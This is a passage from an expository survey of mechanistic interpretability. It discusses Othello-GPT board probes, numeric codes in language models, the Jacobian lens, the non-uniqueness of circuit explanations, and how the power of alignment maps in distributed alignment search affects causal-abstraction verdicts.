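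Both groups also tested whether the model uses the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden states at several layers by gradient descent until the output of their non-linear probe changed for one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board, counting wrong moves and missed ones as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues simply added the probe's "mine" or "yours" vector to the hidden state at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11.

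The recoding refutes the claim that the board code is essentially non-linear. It supports the claim that the model represents the board, since a simpler probe and a simpler intervention now work as well or better. The interventions do not by themselves show that the model's own variable is "mine or yours" and that black and white exist only for human observers, because at any one turn, changing a disc from mine to yours is the same edit as changing its colour. The advantage of the new labels is that the same vector works at every turn, whereas an observer who uses colours has to reverse it after each move. Some independent evidence also fits a computation in terms of mine and yours. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between token positions, that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

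Nanda and colleagues are cautious about what makes a code linear. If a neuron held the squared distance between two objects, an observer looking for distance would call the code non-linear, but one thinking of Newton's law of gravity might consider squared distance the natural variable. Alignment maps raise this problem on a larger scale.

From about the middle of an Othello game, the correct legal moves often become readable at an earlier layer than the complete board does, so the model may have a shortcut for positions with few empty squares that does not need the complete board. It still makes some use of the board in these positions, since interventions late in the game reduced the errors from 1.988 to 0.112. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the basic result to other networks. They trained seven language models on Othello, including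 Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and used an unsupervised method to recover the board with up to 99% accuracy.

### Digits or a helix

A similar problem arises with how ordinary language models code numbers. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, observed that models' numerical errors are often spread across the digits of the answer rather than close to the right value. From probes and interventions, they concluded that models represent each digit separately, on a circle with ten positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the same kind of hidden state as a helix. It combines a straight line, along which a number n grows, with circles that n goes around once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. They proposed that models add two numbers by combining their helices into the helix for the sum.

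The two descriptions match on the ones digit. On the helix's circle with a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 27 and 97 sit at the same point, just as they do on a circle for the ones digit. The descriptions differ on the tens digit. A digit-wise code puts 29 and 30 at 72 and 108 degrees on the tens circle. On the helix's circle with a period of 100, each number is 3.6 degrees after the last, so 29 and 30 are at 104.4 and 108 degrees. For any number below 100, the two codes' angles differ by at most 32.4 degrees, so a probe for one code will usually do fairly well on a network that uses the other. A better test would concentrate on pairs such as 29 and 30, which are 36 degrees apart in the digit-wise code but only 3.6 degrees apart on the helix's circle.

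The two codes handle a carry differently. In a digit-wise code, the tens digits of 27 and 64 add to 8, and a separate step has to add the carried 1. On the circle with a period of 100, 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 64 is at 230.4. Adding the angles gives 327.6 degrees, which is the position of 91. This calculation has no carry step, although a probe could still decode from the hidden states whether the sum needed a carry. The period-100 circle is sensitive to small errors, so it makes sense to combine it with the period-10 circle, which fixes the ones digit. If only the period-100 circle were off by a tenth of a turn, the answer would be wrong by exactly 10, which looks like a mistake in a single digit. The errors that Levy and Geva noticed are therefore not decisive evidence against a helix.

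The two codes are best seen as complementary descriptions of the ones digit, but as competing descriptions of how the model handles tens. A single model could also use both, at different layers or for different tasks. A probe's accuracy can't show which codes the model uses, but interventions that change a number's representation in one code while holding the other fixed might.

### Readable before it has an effect

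Adding a probe's vector to Othello-GPT's hidden state changes the output almost exactly as predicted, which is unusual. Often a probe can read a variable, but adding its vector has no such effect, which is a reason to doubt that the variable meets Harding's criterion of use. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) adopt a similar criterion in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

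*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked the difference over training in Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from different stages of training. The study covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight snapshots of each and four kinds of task, for a total of 192 combinations. For each combination, Xun measured how well a linear probe could read the target variable, how well the model's own output distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and whether adding the probe's direction to the hidden state changed the output. Xun registered the hypotheses and decision rules in advance.

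The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size by training step 1,000, the earliest snapshot. The outputs took much longer. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last snapshot, step 143,000. The interventions had almost no effect. Xun compared each one with pushes of the same size in random directions. Averaged over the tasks, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random ones in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot. Four of the remaining five effects were negative and came within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

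Over training, the hidden states' variation along the probe's direction grew by a factor of up to 57. Xun concludes that models encode the variable ever more strongly in their hidden states while the later layers use it less and less. The first claim is better supported than the second. The largest effect of any intervention was a change of 0.016 in the score of the right answer relative to its closest competitor. In the two largest models, a random push typically changed this relative score by 0.029 and 0.033. The study's own rule treats effects smaller than that as unresolved, so its one positive result and all the other effects in those models are too small to interpret. Even if no intervention had any effect, we would expect about two of the 48 results to fall outside two standard deviations by chance.

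A near-perfect probe at step 1,000, when the outputs are close to chance, may only be detecting differences in prompt wording. A probe on an untrained network would help to check this, but the study has no snapshot before step 1,000. The interventions also changed only one layer, whereas both groups working on Othello-GPT had to change several, because later layers could otherwise draw on information that the intervention had not touched. Xun deliberately chose the simplest intervention to test the assumption that a direction that is good for reading a variable is also good for changing it, and the results count against that assumption. The study did not settle its advance hypotheses about when control emerges, and a replication on two OLMo-2 models was only weakly positive.

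A different measure of use can reverse the order. Wang and colleagues studied 12 linguistic concepts in two Pythia models. They measured how much of the training loss's sensitivity to small changes in the hidden state lay along the directions a probe used, compared with a control probe. This sensitivity had its first clear peak before the steepest rise in readability for 11 concepts in one model and 9 in the other. So the loss can depend on a concept's directions before a probe can read the concept well. This does not directly contradict Xun, because the loss covers every next-token prediction, while the interventions concerned particular answers. But it means "readable first, used later" holds only for some definitions of use.

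### Reading with the model's own vocabulary

A probe needs labels, and with them the observer's idea of what to look for. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced a method in 2026 that does without labels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. The method asks which words a hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, it computes

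J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

which is the average effect of a small change in the hidden state at position t on the final layer's hidden state at the same or a later position t′. The average runs over positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts. The lens then applies the model's own output step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its last hidden state into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. The two lenses agree in late layers, but the Jacobian lens can also read earlier ones.

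*J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the Jacobian lens, compares it with the logit lens on a 34-layer Gemma model, using a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. In the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24.

The vocabulary fixes the possible readings, which removes one of the observer's largest freedoms. The observer still chooses which layers, positions and prompts to average over, and which token stands for which concept. The lens is also biased towards words by construction, so we should expect it to predict what a model will say. Tests are more informative when they look for words that the model uses to reach an answer but doesn't write.

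For these tests, the researchers exchanged two concepts in the hidden state. Each token has a lens vector, a direction along which the hidden state makes that token more likely. If V contains the vectors for two tokens and V† is its pseudoinverse, then c = V†h gives the hidden state's coordinates along them, and the intervention is

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

which leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. After an exchange of "spider" and "ant", it answered 6. Over 50 questions of this kind, with random replacements from the same category, the exchange produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for Haiku 4.5. The lens vector for "ant" might itself have contained some "6", but the exchange took effect earlier in the network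 than a direct exchange of the answers did, which makes this unlikely.

A comparison with trained probes gives perhaps the clearest evidence that information can be readable from hidden states without the model using it. The researchers built a direction for each hidden concept from prompts that implied it, much as an ordinary probe would. They then split this direction into a part that a few lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the relevant lens coordinates at their original values. Most of what such a probe reads may therefore have little direct influence on the answer.

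Whether the model uses a variable also depends on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally readable in both cases. Observers who each tested only one of these tasks would disagree about whether the model uses this representation of the language.

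The lens can miss a variable. When a model continued a text with lines of a certain width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the number of characters in a line, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines. The model evidently had the information in both cases, but in a form that the lens could read only when the model was asked for the count.

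For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, and a separate patching experiment confirmed the order. But in a test where one concept had to serve several different questions, swaps of number words were among the least successful. The model may compute with small numbers outside the directions that the lens can find, or represent them in a form that doesn't match their tokens, such as a helix or digit circles. The lens also has trouble with concepts that need more than one token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. A carried 1 would be particularly hard to identify, because the token "1" could also stand for the last digit of 91.

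## Dividing one network into different sets of variables

An observer can describe Othello-GPT's board by colour or by ownership, and can convert between the two by tracking whose turn it is. The conversion loses no information, but it can change the answer to a causal question about the network. Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand.

### The same task in two circuits

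Given two pairs of objects, such as a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, the task is to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for two identical shapes and two smiling faces, and also for two different shapes and a smiling and a frowning face. It is no for two identical shapes and a smiling and a frowning face. Psychologists have used tasks like this to test abstract thought in infants and animals.

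Let A₁ to A₄ be the four objects, each coded as 0 or 1, and let XNOR be the function that returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. One circuit for the task checks each pair and then compares the results:

B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)
B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)
C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

Another circuit computes the whole answer in one variable and copies it to the output:

D₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)
D₂ = XNOR(XNOR(A₁, A₂), XNOR(A₃, A₄))
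C = D₂

Here D₁ still registers whether the first pair match, but nothing reads it. The 16 possible inputs fall into four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | B₁ | B₂ | D₁ | D₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| different | different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each case has its own combination of D₁ and D₂, so an observer can recover the other variables from them. B₁ equals D₁, and B₂ equals XNOR(D₁, D₂).

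Two observers can disagree about whether the answer depends on the first pair matching, even though B₁ and D₁ have the same value on every input. When both pairs match, an observer who uses B₁ and B₂ can set B₁ to 0 while B₂ stays at 1. The answer changes from 1 to 0, so this observer concludes that it depends on whether the first pair match. An observer who uses D₁ and D₂ can set D₁ to 0 while D₂ stays at 1. The answer stays at 1, so this observer concludes that it doesn't. They disagree because the first holds B₂ fixed and the second holds D₂ fixed. Setting D₁ to 0 while D₂ stays at 1 moves from the top row of the table to the bottom row, which changes both B₁ and B₂, and the effects of these changes on the answer cancel. The observers agree about the inputs, since changing A₁ flips the answer in both circuits.

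Intervening on B₁ in the second circuit is possible but more complicated. Setting B₁ to 1 means fixing D₁ at 1 and replacing the function for D₂ with XNOR(A₃, A₄). Setting B₁ to 0 means fixing D₁ at 0 and replacing the function for D₂ with XOR(A₃, A₄). (Geiger and colleagues give the operation for 1 as the one for 0, but the table shows that this is a slip.) An observer who edits values instead of functions would have to check the state first. To set B₁ to 0, they would flip both D₁ and D₂ if D₁ is 1, and otherwise change nothing.

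Suppose an observer studies the second circuit without knowing how it works and guesses that D₁ carries the variable B₁. A probe on D₁ would be right every time. But with random inputs, interchange interventions on D₁ would have an IIA of 50%, because they never change the output and the hypothesised algorithm predicts a change half the time. With the two-part edit, the IIA would be 100%. Whether this circuit represents "first pair same" as a cause of its answer therefore depends on whether the two-part edit counts as setting one variable.

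Geiger and colleagues are willing to count this as implementing the algorithm, at least in a minimal sense, but they add that such an implementation may explain little. If a child solves the task by checking each pair separately, we would expect the child to cope when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, because the child can compare arrows and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. Finding a complicated edit that simulates B₁ doesn't support a similar prediction. Some translation is often necessary, however. In a network trained on this task, B₁ and B₂ appeared only after a rotation of a hidden layer.

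The general point is older than research on language models. Spirtes notes in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that whether an action manipulates a given variable depends on which other variables are in the description. In his example of two particles on a line, pushing the first particle changes one variable if the variables are the two positions, but changes both if they are the first particle's position and the gap between the particles.

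### Setting an aggregate

A variable can also be too coarse to have a definite effect. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

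In Spirtes and Scheines's invented example, total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of LDL and HDL is high. The risk of heart disease is then 80% if LDL is the high one and 10% if HDL is. The overall rate, calculated from their other figures, is about 48%, so setting total cholesterol to medium could greatly reduce or increase the risk. They call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial would not reveal this ambiguity, because it would produce a single number that depended on how the trial's drug happened to affect LDL and HDL.

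Manipulating an aggregate can have a definite effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another. In a second version of the example, the risk is 10%, 30% or 80% depending only on whether the total is low, medium or high, so it doesn't matter how one sets the total. But HDL also causes another disease, and the effect on that disease remains ambiguous.

The same thing could happen with a carried 1. Suppose a hidden state stores the total of the ones digits, and later layers compute both the last digit and the carry from it. The ones digits in 23 + 14 total 7, and the school method with the carry set to 1 gives 47 instead of 37. An observer might try to set the carry to 1 by copying the relevant part of the hidden state from 27 + 64, where the total is 11, but the model would then answer 41. Copying it from 18 + 18, where the total is 16, would give 46, and only a source with a total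 of 17, such as 18 + 19, would give 47. All three interventions set the carry to 1, so an observer who scored only the tens digit would count them all as successes and might conclude that the state holds only a carry.

This is at least easy to check in a network. The observer can hold the variable's value fixed, vary the input that supplies it, and see whether the output changes.

### How many explanations pass

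These examples began with known variables. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass the usual tests when nobody knows the variables in advance. They used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and learned XOR, the function that returns 1 if its inputs differ. An explanation had to specify which logic gates the network uses to compute its answer and where in the network they are.

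In one search, Méloux and colleagues first tested every possible subnetwork by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether what remained still computed XOR without error. For each subnetwork that did, they then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that the neuron's activations fitted the gate's values. They found 85 such subnetworks, with an average of 535.8 assignments each.

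The other search began with the algorithm. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. For example, a formula can check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or it can check separately for each of the two ways they can differ. An enumeration found 56 formulas of limited depth, and Méloux and colleagues tested two of them on this network. They looked for groups of neurons that could stand for a formula's intermediate values with an IIA of 1. Both formulas had such mappings, 159 in total. Together, the two searches produced 45,702 explanations of one network with six hidden neurons.

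As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with locations, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one assignment of gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate all its subnetworks, but the last few layers alone contained 3,209 that worked. The full network must therefore contain either none or at least 3,209.

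These numbers make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. The same algorithm in two different places counts as two incompatible explanations, even if the places overlap. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a neuron's label has to fit few cases, apart from some added noise. In line with this, training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. And the search that produced 45,543 of the 45,702 explanations never changed a neuron's value to see whether the assigned gate predicted the effect. The 159 mappings passed such a test, which makes them harder to dismiss, especially as they come from only two of the 56 formulas.

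Pretrained language models show something similar. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small models questions that take two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, where the right answer is "France". In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model rank the first step's answer above the final one. Replacing the activations of random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, the group contained two subsets with no neuron in common that each changed the answer.

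One variable spread over many neurons could produce all of these results, so they don't show that the models store the country twice. The effects of the neurons roughly add up, so a group with more than twice the necessary effect can often be divided into two parts that each have enough. This would also explain why separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident (13 of 15 cases) than when it was more confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz calls that comparison exploratory. Disruption also caused part of the effect, since activations from an unrelated question typically removed 85% to 92% of the model's preference for the right answer.

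Another of his experiments shows how a group of neurons can look like a variable even though its values hardly change. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held on new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about a different country had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. An observer who had only set them to zero might have concluded that they represent the capital.

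Different networks can also learn the same behaviour in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that had learned to track, without error, whether a sequence so far contains an odd or even number of 1s. By the paper's criterion, the circuit responsible had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found in a single model through different but defensible choices of analysis. It tested whether these were the same circuit under different descriptions, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

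### When two explanations are equivalent

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. If several explanations predict what a network will do and allow people to control it, any of them may be adequate. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different things but make the same predictions.

This is a good reply when a complete translation exists, as it does for the two descriptions in terms of B and D. Everything one observer says about B₁ and B₂ can be restated in terms of D₁ and D₂, and the observers expect the same result once they agree on what edit to make. The reply is weaker when two explanations predict different results for the same edit to the same neurons. Those explanations are competing hypotheses, and making the edit would rule out at least one of them. Méloux and colleagues doubt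 that we could choose between them by simplicity, since it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to tell whether two interpretations are equivalent, meaning that every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all these networks, they generate variants of a network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They check whether two variants of the same network resemble each other more than they resemble a variant of another network. They measure resemblance by how well a linear function can turn the hidden states of one network into those of the other. The score is 0 if variants of the same network are always more alike, and 1 if there is no difference on average.

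To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each procedure. Four procedures sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks with the same procedure had high scores, while the average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method also worked fairly well on real models identifying who received something in a sentence. The average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

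The method still depends on the observer's choices. The observer needs a circuit to know which parts of a network don't matter, and Méloux and colleagues found many circuits per network. Sun and Toneva also say that equivalence only makes sense at a fixed level of abstraction. The observer must also choose how to measure likeness. No linear function of B₁ and B₂ gives D₂, so the two circuits would count as different under a linear measure applied to these variables, but as the same under a measure that allowed any invertible function.

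Suppose an observer divides a network's coordinates into blocks and computes each high-level variable from one block. A theorem in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) specifies which changes of coordinates preserve every causal abstraction possible with those blocks. They are the changes that apply an invertible function to each block separately and then at most reorder the coordinates, provided that the observer keeps track of where each block has gone. Any other change breaks at least one of the abstractions, because either some high-level variable no longer has a block of its own or setting it no longer means writing a fixed value.

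Both problems occur in the translation from B to D. Computing B₂ requires both D₁ and D₂, and setting B₁ requires knowing the current state. But if the observer treats B₁ and B₂ as one block, a single variable with four values, the translation stays inside the block and neither problem occurs. So the claim that two units together encode which pairs match still holds after the change of variables, but the claim that one particular unit encodes whether the first pair matches does not.

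A change that mixes blocks can still be safe for some abstractions. For example, if A₁ and A₂ both flip whenever A₃ is 1, this doesn't affect whether they match. The theorem shows only that no such change is safe for every abstraction.

The theorem also assumes that the observer already has the right blocks and an exact causal abstraction. Zaghw and colleagues illustrated it with small networks trained to reproduce synthetic data. They hoped to transfer interventions to ten networks. Four of these reproduced the data accurately enough to use, and in those four the transferred interventions had close to the intended effects. Finding suitable blocks in a language model is much harder.

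### Results that fix a representation up to a linear transformation

Another approach is to prove that training leaves little freedom in the representation itself. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that some discrete concepts c, which nobody observes directly, generate both the context x and the next token. They then consider a language model that has learned the true probabilities of the next token. Under certain conditions, its final hidden state f(x) is approximately

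f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

where the bracket lists the log-probability of every possible combination of concept values given the context, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector.

The first condition is that the output vectors of different tokens differ in enough independent directions, which almost certainly holds. The context and next token together must also nearly determine the concepts. Finally, the tokens used for the first condition must imply similar probabilities for the concepts, both on their own and combined with the context. These requirements are difficult to check for real text.

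Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem does not determine how to divide the concepts into variables. The four combinations of B₁ and B₂ are the same four cases as the combinations of D₁ and D₂, so the list in the bracket is the same for both, apart from order. The matrix A can also lose information. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, but a hidden state has at most thousands of numbers, so A would have no inverse. The theorem is better seen as an explanation of why linear methods often work than as a guarantee that a particular variable is the model's own.

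In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) draw a related conclusion from the architecture of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Some parts of a transformer, including the last step before the output, read hidden states linearly. They prove that if such a part can read a feature in every context, the information it uses must always lie in the same subspace. This follows almost directly from the assumption, because a fixed linear map always uses the same directions.

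In one experiment, a small transformer was trained on modular division with a nonlinear output step instead of a linear one. In some runs, the model was right about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same hidden states was right only about 20% of the time. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. So whether the hidden states need a linear code depends on the component that reads them.

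Allowing only linear readings would settle the example of the two circuits, because a linear probe can read B₂ in the circuit that stores it but cannot compute it from D₁ and D₂. The restriction favours the variables that a circuit stores, which seems a good reason to adopt it as a default. The other variables may still play a role, since a transformer also has nonlinear layers that could compute B₂ from D₁ and D₂.

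### A belief or a position in a story

The question of which variable a study has found also arises for large models and more interesting quantities. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how models answer questions about what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. If the character neither filled the container nor saw it filled, the correct answer is "unknown". The main experiments each used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 cases.

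Suppose that in one story Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. In another story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea. Both prompts ask what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues copied the hidden state at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the state contained the answer. But when they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer".

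In both stories, Carla doesn't believe that the cup contains beer. The result makes sense if the hidden state in these layers carries something like "the first drink mentioned", which is tea in one story and beer in the other. Prakash and colleagues call this an ordering ID. They found that the model labels characters and objects by their order of appearance and attaches these labels to the matching drink. When asked the question, the model uses the labels to find the drink's ordering ID, then uses that ID to retrieve the word. Prakash and colleagues call each of these two steps a lookback.

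The variable in layers 34 to 52 is therefore not a belief. It doesn't specify a drink, and the same value leads to different answers in different stories. It does help the model track beliefs, as the paper's title says. The basic stories also give little reason to speak of beliefs rather than facts. Everyone who fills a container is right about what is in it, so the model could use the same labels to answer what the cup actually contains. A character's belief differs from the facts only when the answer is "unknown".

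The experiments on visibility come closer to belief. Each story includes a sentence about whether one character can observe the other's actions, which determines whether the right answer is a drink or "unknown". Prakash and colleagues took hidden states from a story in which the character could see and copied them into one in which the character could not. Copying the states of the visibility sentence at layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, as did copying the states of the question and answer tokens after layer 31. In the layers between, they had to copy both. This suggests another lookback, in which the model retrieves information about the character who is being watched. The results are consistent with this information being that character's ordering ID, but stories with two characters are not enough to determine what it is.

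An observer can still define a variable for what Carla believes is in the cup, as a function of the ordering ID and the drinks in the story. This variable would predict the model's answers well, but setting it would be ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol. To change Carla's belief from coffee to beer, the observer could change the ordering ID to "first" or replace the retrieved word after layer 56. In this story, both edits give "beer". In a story whose first drink was water, changing the ordering ID should give "water", while replacing the word should still give "beer".

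## How the power of the alignment map changes the verdict

Prakash and colleagues copied whole hidden states from one story to another. To change one variable and leave the rest of the state alone, an observer usually has to express the state in new coordinates first. The choice of alignment map, which sets those coordinates, can then determine whether the observer concludes that the model represents the variable.

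The second circuit for comparing pairs is a simple example. Swapping D₁ alone gave an IIA of 50% for the hypothesis that D₁ carries B₁. Now let the observer use the alignment map

φ(D₁, D₂) = (D₁, XNOR(D₁, D₂))

This map is invertible, and its second coordinate equals B₂. If the observer swaps the first coordinate and then converts back, D₂ changes whenever it should. The two-part edit, which has an IIA of 100%, is now a swap of one coordinate. The circuit is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on whether φ is a legitimate change of coordinates. In a trained network, an optimiser has to find φ, and the observer decides how much freedom the optimiser has.

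### Distributed alignment search

The standard method for finding an alignment map is distributed alignment search (DAS). To look for the carry, an observer would proceed as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm and a variable in it, here the school method and the carry.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and the number k of new coordinates that will stand for the carry.
3. Draw a base sum, such as 27 + 64, and a source sum, such as 18 + 11. Run the network on both and apply φ to both hidden states.
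4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base state with those of the source state, apply φ⁻¹, and let the later layers finish from the result.
5. Work out what the algorithm answers after the same swap, here 81, and adjust φ to make this answer more probable.
6. Repeat the last three steps for many pairs of sums, then measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

In symbols, the edited state is

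h′ = φ⁻¹(swapₖ(φ(h_base), φ(h_source)))

and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L(φ) = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | h′ₙ)

where yₙ is the algorithm's answer for the nth pair, and p is the probability that the network gives to this answer when it continues from h′ₙ. An algorithm with several variables needs a separate group of coordinates for each, and each group can take its values from a different source.

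DAS trains φ and keeps the network's weights fixed. The loss depends only on the final answers, so any map whose swaps lead to the right answers is good enough. Unlike a probe, which has to predict the carry correctly, DAS does not test whether the carry can be read from the k coordinates.

### Three families of maps

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three families of alignment maps, each corresponding to an assumption about how networks encode information.

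The identity map leaves the hidden state as it is, so the observer can only swap individual neurons. This makes sense under the privileged bases hypothesis, which holds that neurons are the natural units of a network. To choose which neurons to swap, Sutter and colleagues added them one at a time, always taking the one that reduced the loss most.

An orthogonal map rotates the hidden state and may also reflect it. It suits a network that stores each variable along some set of directions, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes, whether or not those directions line up with neurons. The original version of DAS used orthogonal maps, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still describes DAS as using them.

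For example, suppose that two neurons hold c + m and c − m, where c is the carry and m is something else. In a base state with c = 1 and m = 2, the neurons are at 3 and −1. In a source state with c = 0 and m = 3, they are at 3 and −3. Copying the first neuron from the source changes nothing, although the source has no carry. An orthogonal map can turn the two neurons into one coordinate proportional to c and another proportional to m. Swapping the first coordinate then gives c = 0 and m = 2, as intended. For any orthogonal map, the whole edit reduces to

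h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P projects onto the k chosen dimensions.

The third family is reversible networks, neural networks whose input can be recovered from their output. Each layer splits the vector into two halves and adds to each half in turn a learned function of the other. Subtraction undoes each addition. These maps can bend the space of hidden states in complicated ways, and adding or widening layers makes them more powerful. Using them requires assuming only that the hidden state contains the information in some form, which is the non-linear representation hypothesis.

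### Any algorithm in any network

If the observer puts no limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Theorem 1 of Sutter and colleagues concerns interventions that only use values arising on some input, possibly after other such interventions. Interchange interventions are of this kind. For any algorithm and any network, there is an alignment map under which the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for all these interventions, provided that:

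1. the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
2. different inputs lead to different hidden states at every layer;
3. at every layer and for every possible answer, some hidden state makes the network give that answer, without a tie;
4. the network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order of layers and at least one neuron to spare in every layer;
5. the network solves the task.

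(The theorem treats all the activations in a layer as one state.)

The proof is easiest to follow for the carry at a single layer. By the second assumption, the 8,100 two-digit addition problems all lead to different states. Let φ give these states new coordinates, each of which has a different value for every problem. Each coordinate alone then identifies the problem. Since the problem determines the carry, the observer can let the first coordinate stand for the carry. If nobody intervenes, φ⁻¹ restores the original state, and the network gives the right answer by the fifth assumption.

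Now the observer copies the first coordinate from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64. No sum produces this combination, because its first coordinate belongs to one sum and the rest belong to another. We can therefore choose where φ⁻¹ sends it, and we pick a state that makes the network answer 81. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Since the network is continuous, there are infinitely many more nearby, so every combination can have its own state. φ⁻¹ can thus encode the right answer for each of the 65,601,900 combinations of two different sums through the state it assigns. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

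The map performs all of the algorithm's computation here. The network only has to represent different sums differently and be able to produce each answer. An equally good map exists for an algorithm that stores the first number's tens digit and does everything else in the final step. Requiring a separate block of coordinates for each variable, as Zaghw and colleagues do, does not help, because the maps in the proof meet this requirement with blocks of a single coordinate.

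The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second, if we ignore rounding. The third fails in models where some tokens in the vocabulary can never be the most probable, but this seems to be rare in practice.

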